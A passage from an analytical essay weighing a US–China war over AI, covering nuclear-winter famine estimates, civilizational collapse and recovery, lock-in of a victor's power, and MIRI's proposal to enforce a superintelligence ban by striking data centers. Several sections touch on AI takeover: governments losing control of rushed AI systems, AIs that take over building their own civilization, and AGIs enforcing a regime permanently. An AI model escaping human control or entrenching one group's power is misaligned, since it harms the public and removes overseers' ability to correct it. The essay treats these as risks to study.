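The US Congress asked the National Academies to reassess the science. In a 2025 report, their committee found that uncertainty builds up at each step from explosion to famine, and is greatest about how the fires would behave and how people would behave afterwards. The report doesn't settle the dispute or give a death toll. The committee did no modeling of its own, and its instructions excluded fallout.

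Its most useful correction is to the size of the war. The committee thought countries were more likely to fire about half their weapons than the full arsenals some older studies assumed. It proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and recommended a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets. The largest war in the famine study uses 4,400 weapons, more than twice as many as the committee's largest scenario, and all of them are aimed at urban targets.

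A war between the United States and China over AI might be closer to the 400-warhead scenario, unless Russia joined in. The famine study's wars with 37 and 47 Tg of soot are the nearest match in weapon count and yield, and they leave 2.1 to 2.5 billion people without food. But the soot in those wars comes from burning densely populated South Asian cities, and strikes on missile silos, air bases and remote data centers would probably produce much less.

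The committee also wanted several teams to run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. In October 2026, Toon said that no federal agency had set up a research program. The United Nations may provide the next large review. Its *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* dates the last comparable UN study to 1988. The new panel has 21 members and, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, will report to the General Assembly in 2027.

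*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that ozone loss after an India–Pakistan war would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia, with effects lasting a century. This harm is serious but far smaller than the possible famine. Jehn describes another 2026 study, which found that frost would reach deep enough to disrupt drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

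### Would industrial civilization collapse?

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems at once for more than six months. These systems include industrial farming, water, electricity, transport, telecommunications and government. By that definition, even a war that ruined North America, Europe and China wouldn't count as a global collapse if Brazil or Australia kept its critical systems running.

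In the largest war in the famine study, food supplies fall by about 99% in the United States, China and Russia, but by only two thirds in India, and Australia might still be able to feed its people. Rodriguez reports that some resilience experts expect the world economy to fail if 40% of people die or stop working. She is more optimistic and would expect some regions to keep working if half of humanity died but roads, power lines and the climate were unharmed, though a nuclear war would damage all three.

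Surviving countries would be most vulnerable to the loss of imports. Jehn cites studies of how island nations would cope without imported fuel and how New Zealand would lose access to medicines. Speakers at Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) also stressed the fragility of global supply chains. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, from the nuclear-risk nonprofit NTI, warns that even a limited exchange could bring down food, power and financial systems far from any explosion. After past wars, ruined countries could buy machines and borrow money abroad, but a country cut off from every major manufacturer would have to make do with what it had or learn to make replacements. Nobody has shown how long a country like Australia could do that.

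### Could everyone die?

Extinction would require much greater losses than collapse. In the table's worst famine, about 1.4 billion people in the model would still have enough food. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez considers more extreme losses.

| People killed by the catastrophe | Survivors | Other conditions | Rodriguez's view of extinction within a generation |
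|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | Infrastructure and climate unharmed | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Nuclear winter and ruined infrastructure | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | As above, perhaps with biological weapons too | Fairly unlikely |

She expects many more people to die after the initial catastrophe. In the nuclear winter case, fighting and hunger might reduce 800 million survivors to between a few hundred thousand and tens of millions. But people would have what she calls a grace period, probably one to ten years, when leftover food and tools would keep some of them alive while they learned to farm and fish. The soot would clear within about a decade. Fallout would kill many people but wouldn't reach every inhabited place. Repopulating the Earth might take as few as 100 to 1,000 people.

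Survivors would also live in scattered groups, so one flood or epidemic wouldn't kill them all. Rodriguez illustrates this with 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000. If every group had a 99% chance of dying out, independently of the others, the chance of losing all 800 would be

0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same pessimism about each, it would be 45%.

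Rodriguez's calculation treats the surviving groups' fates as independent, which is optimistic because a nuclear winter would darken the whole sky at once. If there were a 5% chance that some common cause, such as an engineered disease released during the war, killed every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculation understates the risk if the groups' fates are linked. She also says she spent little time on some parts, including only two or three hours on farming in a nuclear winter. Her general conclusion still seems right, because to cause extinction a famine would have to kill almost everyone almost everywhere, and some places would be much less affected than others.

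### Would the survivors rebuild?

Rodriguez has also drafted an estimate of how long humanity would take to recover from a collapse that returned people to hunting and gathering. She guesses that if history ran again, it would take about 10,000 years to get from the start of farming to an industrial revolution, or 90,000 on pessimistic assumptions. Survivors would start with books, metal, machines to study and seeds from vaults, so she supposes they would be 3 to 90 times faster. Her best guess is therefore that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic estimate is 1,000 to 33,000.

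Farming began independently in several parts of the world once the climate became stable, which suggests that people would take it up again. The industrial revolution happened only once, but it spread too fast for another to begin independently elsewhere. Rodriguez notes that some historians think Rome and Song dynasty China came close to industrializing.

In her draft, Rodriguez puts the odds of recovery between 97% and 99.99%. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because she considers only whether a natural disaster would wipe out humanity before it recovered, using a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year. The calculation leaves out permanent stagnation and another war. If the survivors also faced a 1-in-10,000 risk each year of a man-made disaster that permanently ended their chances of recovery, they would have a 99% chance of avoiding it over 100 years, but a 69% chance over 3,700 years. Rodriguez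 warns that the draft is outdated and probably wrong in places, and that she now thinks stagnation is more likely than she did when she wrote it, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

MacAskill is also fairly optimistic. *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on a chapter of his book *What We Owe the Future*, concludes that humanity would probably recover from such a loss, though it could take centuries. One reader recalls the book giving a chance of recovery of about 95% with accessible coal and 90% without it. In a comment on the video, Haydn Belfield, another researcher in the field, says he also thinks a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or be permanent.

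Fuel is the most concrete reason to doubt that humanity would recover. Britain industrialized with coal that lay close to the surface, and much of the world's easily mined coal is gone. *Irrecoverable collapse*, another forum discussion, calls this coal a one-time endowment and discusses whether charcoal could replace it. A small population might manage with charcoal, water power and scrap metal, since it would need less of everything and the old cities would contain plenty of refined steel and copper. But progress would probably be slower, and some industrial processes might remain unavailable for a long time.

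The effect of losing knowledge is harder to judge. Libraries contain far more information than the first industrialists had, but a chemistry textbook is of limited use to someone who has never seen a working laboratory. Rodriguez thinks recovery becomes much harder once everyone who remembers the old systems has died. A hungry and violent society could stop teaching even the scientific method.

Further wars could interrupt recovery several times. About 40% of ordinary conflicts resume within five years of ending, and a nuclear war that used half the world's weapons would leave thousands unused. Surviving governments might fight over farmland, ports or the remaining fuel, and some countries might break up into regions controlled by armed groups. Even if technology recovered, a harsh regime might take hold and make the future worse.

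### What the probability estimates measure

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about nuclear risk as part of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over shorter periods. They estimated the chances that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and that they would reduce the population below 5,000.

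The institute compares the results with earlier estimates of different outcomes. Ord's figure is for an existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published an informal survey in 2008.

| Source | What it estimates | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of people by 2100 | 4% |
| Nuclear specialists | The same | 8% |
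| Superforecasters | Nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.074% |
| Nuclear specialists | The same | 0.55% |
| Ord | Nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe by 2120 | 0.1% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey | Nuclear war causes extinction by 2100 | 1% |

Forecasts from the tournament's superforecasters suggest that a nuclear catastrophe would have about a 2% chance of causing extinction, and those from its specialists suggest about 7%. These figures are rough, because they come from dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe, and that ratio needn't match what any one person believed. They also apply only to wars that kill at least a tenth of humanity. The risk from a randomly chosen nuclear war, which might involve a handful of weapons, would be lower.

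The evidence behind all these numbers is thin. Only 13 of the tournament's participants were nuclear specialists. No war has met the tournament's definition of a nuclear catastrophe, so the forecasters had to choose another starting point. One team noted that this choice could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. The forecasters also disagreed about nuclear winter, and some suspected that researchers exaggerated it to promote arms control. Ord's figure is his own considered judgment. The tournament ended in October 2022, so its forecasts don't reflect the current race between the United States and China over AI.

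None of the tournament's questions covered a permanent collapse that leaves millions of people alive. Such a collapse could damage the future's potential nearly as much as extinction, and Rodriguez's work suggests that it may also be more likely. Ord's estimate includes this outcome but is still lower than the specialists' estimate for extinction alone, so different definitions alone don't explain the gap.

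### The last one percent

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the deaths of the last 1% would prevent all future generations from existing. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* gives this argument as a reason to study recovery.

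The main objection comes from the person-affecting view, which considers only harm to particular people. If it is correct, killing the last 80 million people is terrible mainly for those 80 million, while the first 99% of deaths harm almost 8 billion, so most people's answer is right. Parfit replied that almost any major event changes who meets whom and therefore who is born. It is then hard to explain on this view what would be wrong with leaving a ruined world to people who would otherwise never have existed. Many philosophers accept that this is a problem but don't agree that preventing future lives is as bad as ending present ones.

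Parfit's ranking also needs the 1% to have a good chance of rebuilding. Let P be the value of the lives of everyone now alive, F the value of the future beyond them, and r the chance of recovery. Ignore delay, and suppose that F is lost unless civilization recovers. Killing 99% of people loses

0.99P + (1 − r)F,

and killing the rest loses a further

0.01P + rF.

The second loss is larger only if

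(2r − 1)F > 0.98P.

Parfit's claim can't be true if r is below one half, however valuable the future is. With Rodriguez's or MacAskill's odds of recovery, it is true by a wide margin as long as F is much greater than P. Someone who cares just as much about future generations but is pessimistic about recovery should conclude that a war that kills 99% of people has already done most of the damage.

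### What would be left of AI?

Some hardware would probably survive even a large war. The forecast cited earlier puts the world's AI compute at about 40 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026. If only 1% of that survived, 400,000 would remain, more than the 300,000 or so in the data center that Anthropic rented from xAI. But running the chips would require electricity, cooling and technicians, and the people who survived would have more urgent uses for all of these.

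Trained models would survive too, at least for a time, because copies exist in many countries and anyone can download open-weight models. A small model on a solar-powered computer could answer questions about farming, medicine and repairs for as long as the machine lasted. Storage devices often fail within a decade or two, so someone would have to keep copying the model's files onto working ones. Its answers might make up for some of the lost experience that books can't pass on, and speed up recovery. Rodriguez wrote her draft in 2019 and 2020, before such models existed.

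The supply chain for advanced chips would probably not survive, because nearly all of it is in the Northern Hemisphere, where a nuclear winter would be harshest. The 150 Tg scenario includes attacks on the United States, Japan, Germany and China. If recovery began within a decade, some of the engineers would still be alive to teach others, but after 50 years almost nobody alive would have worked in a modern fab.

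A small population would also limit recovery, because chipmaking draws on thousands of specialized suppliers that only a large, rich economy can support. If 80 million people survived, the population would take about 125 years to return to a billion at 2% annual growth, or about 250 years at 1%. AI would therefore be among the last technologies to return, even if the survivors had complete instructions for building it. After a milder war that left industry working in the south, the delay might be a few decades.

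The next table compares such delays with the three years that a campaign against data centers might cause. As before, the future reaches a high plateau early and lasts until a fixed end date. (If the end date moves with progress, even a long delay loses almost nothing.)

| Delay | Share lost, 10,000-year future | Share lost, million-year future | Share lost at a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
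| 3 years | 0.03% | 0.0003% | 14% |
| 50 years | 0.5% | 0.005% | 92% |
| 300 years | 3% | 0.03% | nearly 100% |
| 3,700 years | 37% | 0.4% | nearly 100% |

At a 5% discount rate, a recovery that takes 300 years is hardly better than no recovery at all.

### An example with both risks

Suppose a nuclear war has a 20% chance of causing industrial civilization to collapse. After a collapse, there is a 5% chance that humanity never recovers, and otherwise recovery delays the future by 300 years. If c is the chance of collapse, n the chance of no recovery, and s the share of the future lost to the delay, the expected loss is

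c × (n + (1 − n) × s).

For the 10,000-year future, s is 3%, so this comes to

0.2 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 1.6%.

The expected loss from nuclear war is over 50 times the loss from a three-year delay. Nearly two thirds of it comes from the chance that humanity never recovers. The delay while humanity recovers would matter more than that chance only if it lasted over about 530 years. In a million-year future, the expected loss is about 1%, almost all of it from the chance of no recovery. At a 5% discount rate, the expected loss is 20%, and the chance of no recovery makes practically no difference.

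The example counts only wars that cause a collapse. If the other 80% of wars each set AI back 20 years, they would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the loss in the 10,000-year future, but about 50 points at a 5% discount rate. An impatient government would therefore worry most about how quickly it could rebuild after a war that civilization survived.

The chance of no recovery is also the least certain number. If it were 0.1%, near the optimistic end of Rodriguez's range, the expected loss in the 10,000-year future would be 0.6%. If it were 30%, because coal was scarce and the survivors kept fighting, the loss would be 6.4%. Neither figure includes the deaths, which could number in the billions even if humanity recovered completely.

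## Could a war leave a worse future, or save a better one?

People could survive a war over AI, rebuild everything it destroyed and still end up with a permanently worse future. But some people who fear superintelligence think governments must be ready to use force against it, because an unsafe superintelligence would be worse than a war.

### How much is there to lose?

In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors. "Surviving" is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. "Flourishing" is how good the future would be if we avoid that loss, as a fraction of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. He thinks the first is probably above 80% and the second below 10%. At exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future is 8% of the value of the best feasible future.

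Suppose a war leaves the chance of survival at 80% but lowers flourishing from 10% to 9%. The expected value falls from 8% to 7.2%, just as it would if flourishing had stayed at 10% and the chance of survival had dropped to 72%. A seemingly small loss of quality can therefore do as much harm as a large rise in the risk of catastrophe.

This result depends on MacAskill's low figure for flourishing, which rests on philosophical arguments about how hard it is to reach a near-ideal future. Someone who thinks any free and prosperous world would be close to ideal might put flourishing at 80%. A one-point fall in quality would then be no worse than a one-point fall in the chance of survival.

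### How a victor could stay in power

Conquerors have rarely controlled the future for long. They died, their successors wanted other things, and rivals or new technologies overturned what they had built. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) explains how AI could remove most of these limits. A decisive victory in war could remove the rivals.

A victor that wanted to make its constitution permanent could train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and put the AGI in charge of military and police robots. It could keep copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As later versions learned and changed, the victor could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

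A dictator could go further and fill the government with AI copies of himself. Most of the population might eventually be AIs too, and he could have them designed to support him. He would have little need for a secret police if nobody wanted to rebel.

The victor wouldn't need all this technology at once. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for only ten years but uses them to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After ten such periods, the government has lasted 10,230 years. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each period, its chance of lasting that long is about 35%. With a 50% chance for each period, the total falls to about 1 in 1,000. An ordinary regime with a constant 1% risk of collapse each year would have almost no chance of lasting that long.

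A war could easily provide the first ten years. Governments at war take emergency powers and watch their citizens more closely, and the winner may face no serious rival for some time. MacAskill also expects an intelligence explosion to turn even a small lead into a decisive one. An attack that set one country's AI back by a year or two might therefore determine who holds power long after the broken machines are replaced.

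### Secrecy, distrust and wartime values

A war with no clear winner could also damage the future. The surviving governments might hide their AI projects from one another and skip safety tests to save time, which would make them more likely to lose control of what they built. Forethought points out that AIs that took over would probably build a civilization of their own. How bad that would be depends on what one thinks of their civilization, though MacAskill suspects most of his readers would consider it worse than a human one.

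Distrust would also make some of the best peaceful arrangements harder to reach. Two countries could in principle sign a treaty that AGIs enforced on both sides, but each would have to verify that the other's military AIs obeyed it. Countries that had recently bombed each other's data centers might refuse to let inspectors into the new ones. War could also do the lasting damage to courts, elections and the press that Federle and colleagues found, which would weaken some of the main protections against a government that wants to keep its emergency powers.

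Wartime hatred normally fades as new generations grow up. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945 and are now close allies. But MacAskill expects that people will one day be able to choose the values of the AIs they create, perhaps those of their children, and even their own. For example, a political extremist might choose to be permanently loyal to a party. If people gained these powers soon after a war, they could make permanent the hatred that their grandchildren would otherwise have dropped.

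### Would such an order last?

Almost every order that its founders meant to be permanent has ended, which is good reason to doubt that a new one would last forever. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The analogy shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but not that change is about to stop. MacAskill isn't confident that it is. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, which leaves most of the variance in place.

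An AGI can preserve a regime only if it reliably does what the regime wants, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on this problem for over 20 years, says the problem is not on track to be solved before the leading companies build superintelligence. If MIRI is right, a victor that rushed to entrench itself would be more likely to lose control of its AI than to rule forever.

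A nuclear war could destroy the power plants and chip factories that an AI-run state would need. A country that wins a short, limited war with its industry intact is therefore the most likely to found a permanent regime.

Peace might also end with one country dominating the world. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to make one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest even without a war, so only the extra risk counts against the war. Suppose the chance of one country dominating the world is 40% with peace and 60% after a war, and that permanent domination would halve the value of the future. If domination were always permanent, the war would lower the future's expected value by 12.5%. If it were permanent only one time in ten, the loss would be about 1%. Without discounting, even a 1% loss would far outweigh the loss from a delay of a few years.

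It is harder to know whether a particular victory would make things worse. Americans and Chinese people might agree that a war's outcome would shape the next thousand years but fear opposite outcomes.

### The case for enforcing a ban by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thinks superintelligence itself is the greatest threat to the future. In a 2023 article for TIME magazine, he called on governments to shut down all large AI training runs, including military ones, and to track every AI chip sold. He wrote that if a country outside the international agreement built a large cluster of chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". They should also say, he wrote, that nuclear-armed allies would run some risk of such an exchange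 to prevent large training runs.

The conclusion follows fairly easily from his premises. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas he expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, restates the case and corrects some common versions of it. He opposes using nuclear weapons against data centers because a conventional missile would be enough. He imagines North Korea, which has perhaps 50 nuclear weapons, stealing chips and building an unmonitored data center. He says the great powers should first explain that they are terrified and will destroy the data center unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond to a strike with nuclear weapons, but he would support the strike despite that risk. He wants the threat to be blunt because unclear threats can cause wars. On one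 view, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook the politeness of British warnings for weakness.

Yudkowsky doesn't believe isolated attacks would help. A superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people anywhere, and if one company closed, others would buy the chips it would have used. He argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly. His argument therefore supports enforcing a worldwide ban, but not a country bombing a competitor and then continuing to build superintelligence itself.

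MIRI has since drafted such a ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 computer operations, somewhat fewer than were used to train several well-known models of 2025, and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence, since better algorithms could otherwise make up for the limits on hardware.

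If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, the draft's article on "Protective Actions" allows members to sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. Except in an emergency, they must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. They must limit harm to civilians where practical and state publicly what would make them stop, and they may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the coalition's council reviews each attack. A country that leaves the agreement can still be a target.

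MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short version of the draft, still calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. When Scher and colleagues published a conference version in July 2026, they acknowledged that the political will for an agreement didn't yet exist.

The draft is most convincing when the offender is a small country. If the United States or China broke the agreement, the other would have to attack a major nuclear power or let the violation continue, much the same choice it would have without an agreement. A nuclear power might also see an ultimatum as blackmail. Giving in could invite further demands, so it might refuse, hide its data centers and work faster. If most of the world were frightened enough to risk nuclear war, it would probably also be willing to cut off the offender's chip supply and spend enormous sums on safety research.

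MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which gives one researcher's own views, points out that the 2023 proposal also assumes that outsiders can see dangerous progress and interrupt it in time.

### Is time gained by force worth as much?

Supporters of a ban want time to make AI safe. The developer of the strike model described earlier argues that the few years an attack might gain would be of poor quality.

An attacked government would probably move its AI work into fortified sites under military or intelligence control. It would then concentrate on capabilities that could defeat the attacker, because the attack would have shown how much it needed them. Safety researchers might gain three years but have little access to the most dangerous systems. An attacker that feared how its rival would use superintelligence would have given that rival a strong reason to use it without mercy. Inspectors might arrive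 after the attack, but a country that accepted them under threat of force would have a strong incentive to deceive them.

Algorithms could also keep improving in secret. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a project would need only 1/27 as much computing. Progress would probably be slower with fewer chips for experiments, but a new project could still be much smaller and easier to hide than the one the attacker bombed.

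If it worked, an agreed halt could restrict the algorithms as well as the chips. Scher and colleagues would use the time to build up alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They suggest lifting the restrictions once the field has been solving alignment problems for years and there is a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. A pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

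Barnett and Scher, who both contributed to the draft, had earlier compared several strategies in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The next table shows some of their ratings. "Bad lock-in" means harmful values or conditions that become permanent, such as a global authoritarian regime.

| Strategy | Loss of control over AI | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Mid |
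| Threats of sabotage | Mid | High | Mid |
| American race for dominance | High | High | High |

These judgments come from people who favor a halt and assume that countries can achieve one. Even so, they think a halt carries some risk of lock-in. Governments would have to track chips and researchers, and Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could abuse those powers. They think a race to superintelligence would be worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

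Time gained by agreement can also turn out badly. If a member cheated, the more careful countries would have stopped while the least careful one continued. Time gained by force can sometimes lead to something better. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. But they had frightened each other without bombing each other's territory, and negotiating would be much harder after an attack that destroyed dozens of data centers.

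### When would a strike protect the future?

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will erase the future, and a strike on data centers would cut this to 18% by delaying superintelligence for three years. The strike has a 10% chance of causing a nuclear war, which in turn has a 2% chance of erasing the future. The expected value of the future, as a share of what it would be without any of these losses, is

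(1 − a) × (1 − w × e) × (1 − k) × (1 − s).

Here a is the risk from AI, w is the chance of nuclear war, e is the chance that such a war erases the future, k is any lasting reduction, and s is the share of the future lost to delay, which is 0.03% for three years in a 10,000-year future. On these numbers, and with no lasting reduction, the strike raises the future's expected value from 80% to 81.8%, despite a 1-in-10 chance of nuclear war.

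The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Case | Risk from AI, without and with the strike | Chance of nuclear erasure | Lasting reduction | Value without the strike | Value with the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20%, 18% | 0.2% | 0 | 80% | 81.8% |
| The strike leaves a less free or cooperative world | 20%, 18% | 0.2% | 3% | 80% | 79.4% |
| Nuclear war is likelier and deadlier | 20%, 18% | 3.5% | 0 | 80% | 79.1% |
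| Secrecy makes AI more dangerous | 20%, 21% | 0.2% | 0 | 80% | 78.8% |
| A pessimist expects a lasting ban to follow | 95%, 90% | 0.2% | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| A pessimist expects only a delay | 95%, 95% | 0.2% | 0 | 5% | 5% |

In the starting case, a lasting reduction of just over 2% cancels the benefit. The pessimist who expects a ban can accept far greater losses, because the strike doubles humanity's chance of having a future. The delay from a ban lasting decades would add a few tenths of a percent to the loss, too little to matter here. But a pessimist who expects only a delay would take on the nuclear risk for no lasting benefit. This is why Yudkowsky can favor bombing a data center to preserve a worldwide ban and still see no point in isolated attacks.

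People disagree most visibly about the risk from AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. They can't work out the odds from past cases, because nobody has built a superintelligence. Their estimates depend largely on whether they expect alignment to be an ordinary engineering problem that people can solve through trial and error, or one in which the first serious failure kills everyone.

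The effect of the strike on that risk matters just as much and gets less attention. People who think safety research mainly needs more time will expect a delay to help, while those who think it needs openness and cooperation may expect the same delay to do harm. The effect also depends on who attacks. A state that bombs its rival's data centers while still racing to build its own AI lowers the risk only if its own AI is safer, and its leaders are poorly placed to judge that.

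The world a strike saves may also be worse than average. MacAskill argues that a world that narrowly escapes extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated, badly led or vulnerable in the long run. If the futures a strike saves were only half as good as the others, the strike's benefit in the starting case would fall from 1.8 percentage points to 0.8.

A government that discounts the future at 5% a year would reach a different answer from the same facts. At that rate, the three-year delay removes so much value that the strike lowers the expected value from 80% to about 70% and looks like a bad mistake.

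The answer changes again if we count only people who are already alive. In a world of a little over eight billion, cutting the risk of extinction by two percentage points saves about 160 million lives on average. A 10% chance of a nuclear war that kills 2.5 billion people takes 250 million lives on average, so the strike does more harm than good unless the chance of nuclear war is below about 6.6%. For the pessimist who expects a lasting ban, the strike saves about 410 million lives on average and is still worth the risk.
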